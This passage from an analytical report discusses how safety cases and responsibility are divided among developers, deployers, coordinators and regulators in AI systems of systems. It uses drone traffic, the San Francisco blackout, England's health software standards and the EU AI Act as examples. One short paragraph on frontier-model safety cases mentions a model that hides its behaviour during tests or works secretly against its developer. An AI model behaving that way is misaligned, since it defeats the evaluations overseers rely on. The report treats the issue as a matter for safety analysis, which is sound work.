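Like the defence accidents, the blackout cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has published a list of similar events. It also cannot be used to compare companies. Tesla told the CPUC that the power cut had not affected its vehicles, but those had human drivers. Zoox, which was testing driverless cars in the city, did not have an answer ready at the January conference.

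The harm is also difficult to measure. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Calls to 911 rose by only 43% over an average day, so people being readier to report problems probably doesn't explain the whole increase in incidents. But the city concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout itself. Human drivers also block ambulances in traffic jams, and nobody counted how often they did so that evening.

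The blackout alone does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. The company says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. A DMV official told the Assembly that it was too early to say definitively whether driverless cars were safer, though the trend looked good. Crash statistics would not include the harm in this case, because they do not count a car that waits at a dark signal and delays an ambulance by 40 minutes.

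One large power cut without a similar backlog would be equally weak evidence that Waymo's repairs work. Even if the repairs left a one-in-three chance of such a backlog in each large power cut, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in three large power cuts in a row.

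## What each party can claim, and who answers for the whole

Before the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could have shown that its cars recognised dark traffic signals, but not that they would stay out of the way of ambulances in a large power cut, because that also depended on the utility, the phone networks and the city. A party can honestly claim safety only as far as it can test, control or obtain from others what the claim depends on.

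### Model claims for four parties

Suppose that Heron now buys its collision-avoidance model from a developer called Kestrel. A city programme coordinates Heron, Swift and the traffic service, and the aviation regulator approves each operator. With invented figures, their claims might look like this:

| Party | A claim it could support | Conditions | An overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel (model developer) | Version 4 chose a safe turn in all 3,000 test encounters, so it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such encounters | Version 4 only; the listed weather and speeds; positions at most 2 seconds old | "Our model is safe for delivery drones" |
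| Heron (deployer) | Over this suburb, a Heron drone that has to give way comes within 30 metres of the other drone in fewer than 2 in 1,000 encounters | Kestrel's conditions; at most 50 drones in the air; other operators' software as tested | "Our drones cannot collide" |
| City programme (coordinating body) | On 1 December, the members' contracts fitted together, and the versions then in use passed 3,000 joint encounters | Lapses when a member changes its software; excludes encounters among three drones or with outsiders | "Drone traffic over the suburb is safe" |
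| Regulator | Heron's evidence met the published conditions for approval | Heron's evidence is accurate, and Heron reports incidents and changes | "Approved drones are safe to fly together" |

Kestrel does not know which drones will carry its model or what will fly near them, so it can describe the model's behaviour only under stated conditions. Aviation already treats software this way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, which it assesses only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

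Heron's figure is higher than Kestrel's because it allows another 1 in 1,000 for the drone's motors and controls. If each of those two limits holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. Heron also has to repeat Kestrel's conditions. If its safety case cites Kestrel's 1 in 1,000 but leaves out the condition on the age of the positions, its claim about the drone is false, even though Kestrel's claim about the model is true.

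The regulator can easily overclaim by accident. It may have approved Heron in March and Swift in June, each on good evidence, without anyone examining the two together.

### How the claim for the whole weakens

The coordinating body's claim depends on what it can obtain from the owners, which shrinks from directed to virtual arrangements. These are the strongest claims that each type could normally support:

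| Type | Strongest honest claim about the whole | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "The traffic is acceptably safe within these limits. We tested this configuration, and nothing changes without our approval." | Evidence of a hazard that the tests missed |
| Acknowledged | "The traffic is acceptably safe in the configuration we tested, while the owners keep their agreements with us." | An owner breaks or renegotiates an agreement |
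| Collaborative | "The members' published claims fit together, and an assessor has checked the evidence behind them. Some combinations remain untested." | A member leaves or changes its system without notice |
| Virtual | Nobody can speak for the whole. Heron can say, "From January to June, our drones kept 30 metres from every aircraft they detected." | Any change in the traffic |

The claim for a directed system is a prediction about the whole system, while the claim for a virtual system is a record of one owner's past. A coordinating body can base a claim on its powers only after it has used them. The task force over Iraq in 1994 could have ordered compatible radios, but until it did, it could justify only a weaker claim.

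### York's BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York propose a template for the safety case of a whole AI system. They call it balanced because it weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness; integrated because it connects social and technical claims; and grounded because it keeps established safety practices, such as starting from hazards in a particular setting.

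The template has four kinds of module:

- The ethics argument claims that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. For the drones, it would have to consider residents who live under the flight paths but never order anything.
- The system argument claims that the AI system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", both inside and outside its intended conditions.
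- The argument for a model trained for one purpose claims that the model meets the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to it, in a defined environment.
- The argument for a general-purpose model claims that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

Each claim about a model has to support a claim about the system around it. In one of the York examples, a satellite uses a neural network to look for wildfires and alerts a ground station, which passes the alert to the authorities. The safety requirement is that emergency services learn of a fire within three hours of its start. Suppose the satellite passes over every two hours. A fire that starts just after one pass can't be seen until the next, which leaves only an hour to detect it and get the alert to emergency services. If the ground station's owner adds a manual check that takes 70 minutes, that alert will be late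 even if the network never misses a fire.

The template also lets engineers trace a hazard back to a model's training. In another example, an AI system recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can be dangerous, and the system recommended one in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers changed the training to penalise such jumps, the figure fell to 8%.

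Several system arguments can support a single ethics argument. Habli and colleagues give the example of an aviation case with one argument for ground equipment and another for airborne equipment. This suits an air navigation authority that can assemble both. Heron, Swift and the traffic service could each fill in a system argument, but the template does not specify which of them would cover the encounters between their systems, or who has the duty and the necessary access to write the case it requires for the whole.

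### What safety cases for frontier models cover

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish preliminary safety cases for them. These cases are mostly based on what a model can do, regardless of setting. Typically, the developer claims that its model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, or that its controls would prevent the model from doing so. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published a case that a model is unable to work secretly against its developer.

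A model that hides its behaviour during tests is a concern wherever people use it, and Habli and colleagues compare this capability to a common-cause failure. If Heron and Swift both build on the same model, neither can remove a fault in it. The developer is best placed to find that fault, so the developer's safety case should address it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the frontier-model literature concentrates on the decision to release a model and gives much less detail about earlier choices in training or what happens to the model later. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe. They acknowledge that some of the literature discusses the whole life of a model, but only briefly.

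For systems of systems, the setting is the more important omission. A safety case showing that a model cannot help to build weapons contains no evidence about how the model steers a drone near one of Swift's. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds an application has to do the hazard analysis, because the model's developer does not know the environment. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to those builders. Heron would probably want a list of known failure modes and a promise to be told before the model changes.

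Bloomfield and Rushby also give three warnings that apply to both kinds of safety case. The first is that people draw the system's boundary around the algorithm alone and leave out the people and services it depends on. They mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update disabled millions of Windows computers. An update service can therefore be a hazard even if the AI it delivers is sound.

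The second concerns requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from software failing to meet its specification. The failures came from safety requirements that were wrong or missed a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A developer would not find such an error by testing its model more thoroughly against the same requirements.

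The third is that the tests available for learned systems give "very low confidence", which is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby want a separate component to check the AI as it runs. Heron can fit one to its own drones, but if Heron's and Swift's checks both make their drones climb, the two could still collide. Each application builder is responsible for hazards in its own application, but nobody has yet been made responsible for encounters between Heron's drones and Swift's.

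### England's paired health standards

In England, two standards divide responsibility for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other body that puts the software into use. The 2018 versions of both standards require the organisation to appoint an experienced clinician as safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. The hospital can build on the manufacturer's report, but it must assess the software in its own setting.

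Suppose an AI tool warns nurses about sepsis, and its manufacturer assumes that laboratory results arrive within 30 minutes. If the hospital's laboratory system sends results only once an hour, only the hospital is likely to notice the mismatch. The hospital runs both systems and employs the people who use them, so it has a reason to look for such problems and the power to act on them.

The two standards work less well when patients or data move between organisations. If the sepsis tool also relies on an ambulance service's records, the hospital and the ambulance service may each write a good safety case for their own use, but neither standard gives one authority over the other. The hospital can make a safety argument for interactions within its own organisation, where the arrangement resembles a directed or acknowledged system of systems, but it has to rely on agreements for interactions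 outside it.

### The EU's supply-chain rules

The European Union's AI Act also divides duties between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has most of the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and technical documentation. The deployer must follow the instructions, supervise the system and report serious problems. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

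The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A grid company that ignores such a notice and uses a general assistant to control voltage would take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

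Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models, tools and components, specifying the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The amendment added breaches of these duties to the offences that can lead to fines.

Few of these duties apply yet. The current dates are:

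- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the harmonised standards that companies need for high-risk AI, and had published only one, on quality management.

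All these duties apply along a supply chain. They could help Heron get information from Kestrel, but Heron and Swift supply nothing to each other, so they would owe each other nothing under these rules. A provider must document how its system interacts with other systems, but this does not oblige the owners of those systems to cooperate.

There is a further gap for drones. The Act leaves AI in cars, drones and, since the amendment, machinery mostly to the laws for those products. European aviation rules have to take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, but the amendment does not add the supply-chain duties to those rules, so the regulator would have to create such duties separately.

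The Act's definition of a safety component is also poorly suited to hazards that arise from interactions. A component counts if its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger them. An AI controller that helps a household earn more from its solar panels may fall outside this definition, because nobody is in danger if one fails. Yet a hundred thousand identical controllers could disturb the grid without any of them failing, if they all responded to a price signal in the same second.

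Even full compliance would therefore leave open whether a product is safe. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) found no structured argument in European law that explains why meeting its requirements makes a product safe. They propose using safety cases to supply one. For a system of systems, that argument would also have to cover neighbouring systems to which the manufacturer has no legal connection.

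### Causing, being obliged and being liable

Different parties can be responsible for the whole in different senses. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several. A party is causally responsible if it helped to bring about an outcome. It has role responsibility if its job includes a duty, such as checking a safety case. It is legally liable if it can be made to pay compensation or face punishment. A party can be liable without having caused anything, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

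Suppose a Heron drone hits a Swift drone because a position was 3 seconds old. The traffic service helped cause the collision by sending old data, Heron by leaving too small a gap, and Swift by flying fast. All three may have kept their own contracts, but nobody had the role responsibility that mattered most, which was to compare those contracts. A court might still make Heron pay, perhaps because its drone had to give way.

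Ryan and colleagues draw diagrams of who has to do what, and with which information. They then look for failures such as a duty that is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. In this example, the diagram would show, before anyone flew, that nobody had been assigned to check that the data are fresh enough for every operator. The check takes little effort, but it can find problems only with duties that somebody thought to include.

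The 2023 paper also covers moral responsibility, which it treats as a matter of deserving praise or blame. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, bases it on answerability instead. A party is answerable if others can reasonably ask it to justify what it did, whether or not it deserves blame. This standard is useful for a coordinating body. The city programme may be unable to stop Swift from updating its software, but residents can fairly ask why the programme kept listing Swift as tested afterwards.

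Both papers warn about liability sinks, people (usually operators) who take the blame for an AI system's output that they may not have understood. An organisation can become one too if a law makes it answer for a whole system that it cannot see or change.

### Appointing an integrator by law

One proposal is to give an organisation, the integrator, a legal duty to argue that the interactions between systems are safe, and the powers it needs to do so. In the suburb, the integrator would write the missing module about encounters, arrange joint tests and decide whether a new configuration may fly.

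The case for having an integrator is that the work will otherwise go undone. Each owner gains most from testing its own product, while the benefit of a joint test is spread over everyone. After decades of voluntary rules, the North American grid still needed a body with binding powers. Ryan and colleagues cite the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who argued that when many parties contribute to an outcome, additional bodies should be responsible for oversight. Thompson also wanted conflicting duties to go to different organisations. By that rule, Heron should not be the integrator, because it would profit from finding its own drones safe.

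Opponents can reply that a legislature can impose a duty on an integrator more easily than it can give the integrator the knowledge to carry it out. An integrator that cannot see Swift's test results would become a liability sink, and the Pentagon's coordinators show that a central team may achieve little without control over the owners. A strong integrator's mistakes can also affect every party at once. For example, Spain's binding central rule setting a fixed ratio for solar and wind plants made the blackout worse.

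The law could reduce the first problem by pairing the duty with specific powers, such as the power to demand test results, order joint tests and block an update. The second problem is harder to reduce, though independent assessors could challenge the integrator's rules. Appointment looks most practical where a regulator already controls entry, as with delivery drones. It can't cover a virtual arrangement whose members nobody can list.

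### Linked cases without a case for the whole

The second position is that nobody will write a convincing case for the whole, so each owner should publish the claims from its own case, cite its neighbours' claims and list the interactions that nobody has covered. Bloomfield and Rushby see a potential benefit in sets of linked cases, and England's health standards already pair two cases.

The main advantage of linked cases is that they would show residents where the evidence stops. A document entitled "safety case for the suburb's airspace" could reassure residents even if it rested on three companies' unverified promises. Owners could also start linking their cases at once, without a new law or a new organisation.

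The weakness is that accidents can happen in the gaps between the safety cases, where each owner can blame another. Publishing a list of the gaps does not close them. Defenders can answer that the list gives the regulator grounds to act, for example by refusing to approve night flights until someone has tested the systems together, but this brings back part of the integrator's role.

Experience with the method is also limited. Kelly introduced modular safety cases in 2001, but *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes their wider adoption as still an open question.

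### Thin evidence for safety cases

Both positions assume that safety cases are worth their cost, but there is little research evidence for this. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, call the evidence for its value "poor". The main review relied on published literature and on what practitioners said in interviews. Reports of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ so much, and a company is unlikely to build the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, to see whether it helped.

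Critics also think safety cases can do harm. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it is not. Preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the official review found after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Some specialists would rather spend the money on detailed, prescriptive standards.

The reply is that most safety activities have the same problem. Wolny and colleagues point out that many accepted methods in this kind of engineering also lack strong evidence, because good experiments are slow and expensive. Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether, and when, safety cases work better than the alternatives. Prescriptive rules can fail too, as Spain's fixed ratio did.

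This limits what safety cases can prove without making them useless. A regulator that requires one from Heron cannot say how much the requirement reduces collisions, but it can say that the document exposes assumptions, such as the age of the data, that others can check. That benefit is plausible, and it may be the most important one for owners who cannot inspect each other's systems.

### Resilience, limits and liability

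The third position puts less effort into predicting interactions and more into limiting the harm when they go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events that designers planned for from resilience to everything else. Backups help with planned-for events, but resilience to the rest may require spare capacity and more varied systems, which cost more in normal times. They also report the view that many large failures come from ordinary variations that happen to coincide. Listing broken parts would not prevent such failures, but a system with more slack might survive them.

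Exposure limits are simple and often need little information about other owners. If drones fly at random, encounters rise with the square of the number of drones in the air. Cutting the limit from 50 drones to 25 would halve the deliveries but reduce encounters by about three-quarters. The limit works even if nobody understands how Heron's software and Swift's react to each other.

Having to pay for damage would give Heron a reason to find hazards that no regulator has listed. The European Union has strengthened liability to consumers through its revised product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive lets courts presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

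These measures have limits. A recovery measure can be part of a dangerous interaction, as when Spain's grid cut off customers and the voltage rose further. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want such measures to loosen the connections between systems. Liability works badly when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. If an accident could cost €100 million and Heron is worth €20 million, Heron risks only a fifth of the loss. Compulsory insurance would help, but it can't make up for a death, and insurers need some way to judge the risk.

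Limits and fallbacks also need evidence. Someone has to show that the traffic service enforces the cap of 25, and that a drone landing in an emergency avoids people. Heron would still have to write a safety case for these, though a shorter one with fewer assumptions about Swift.
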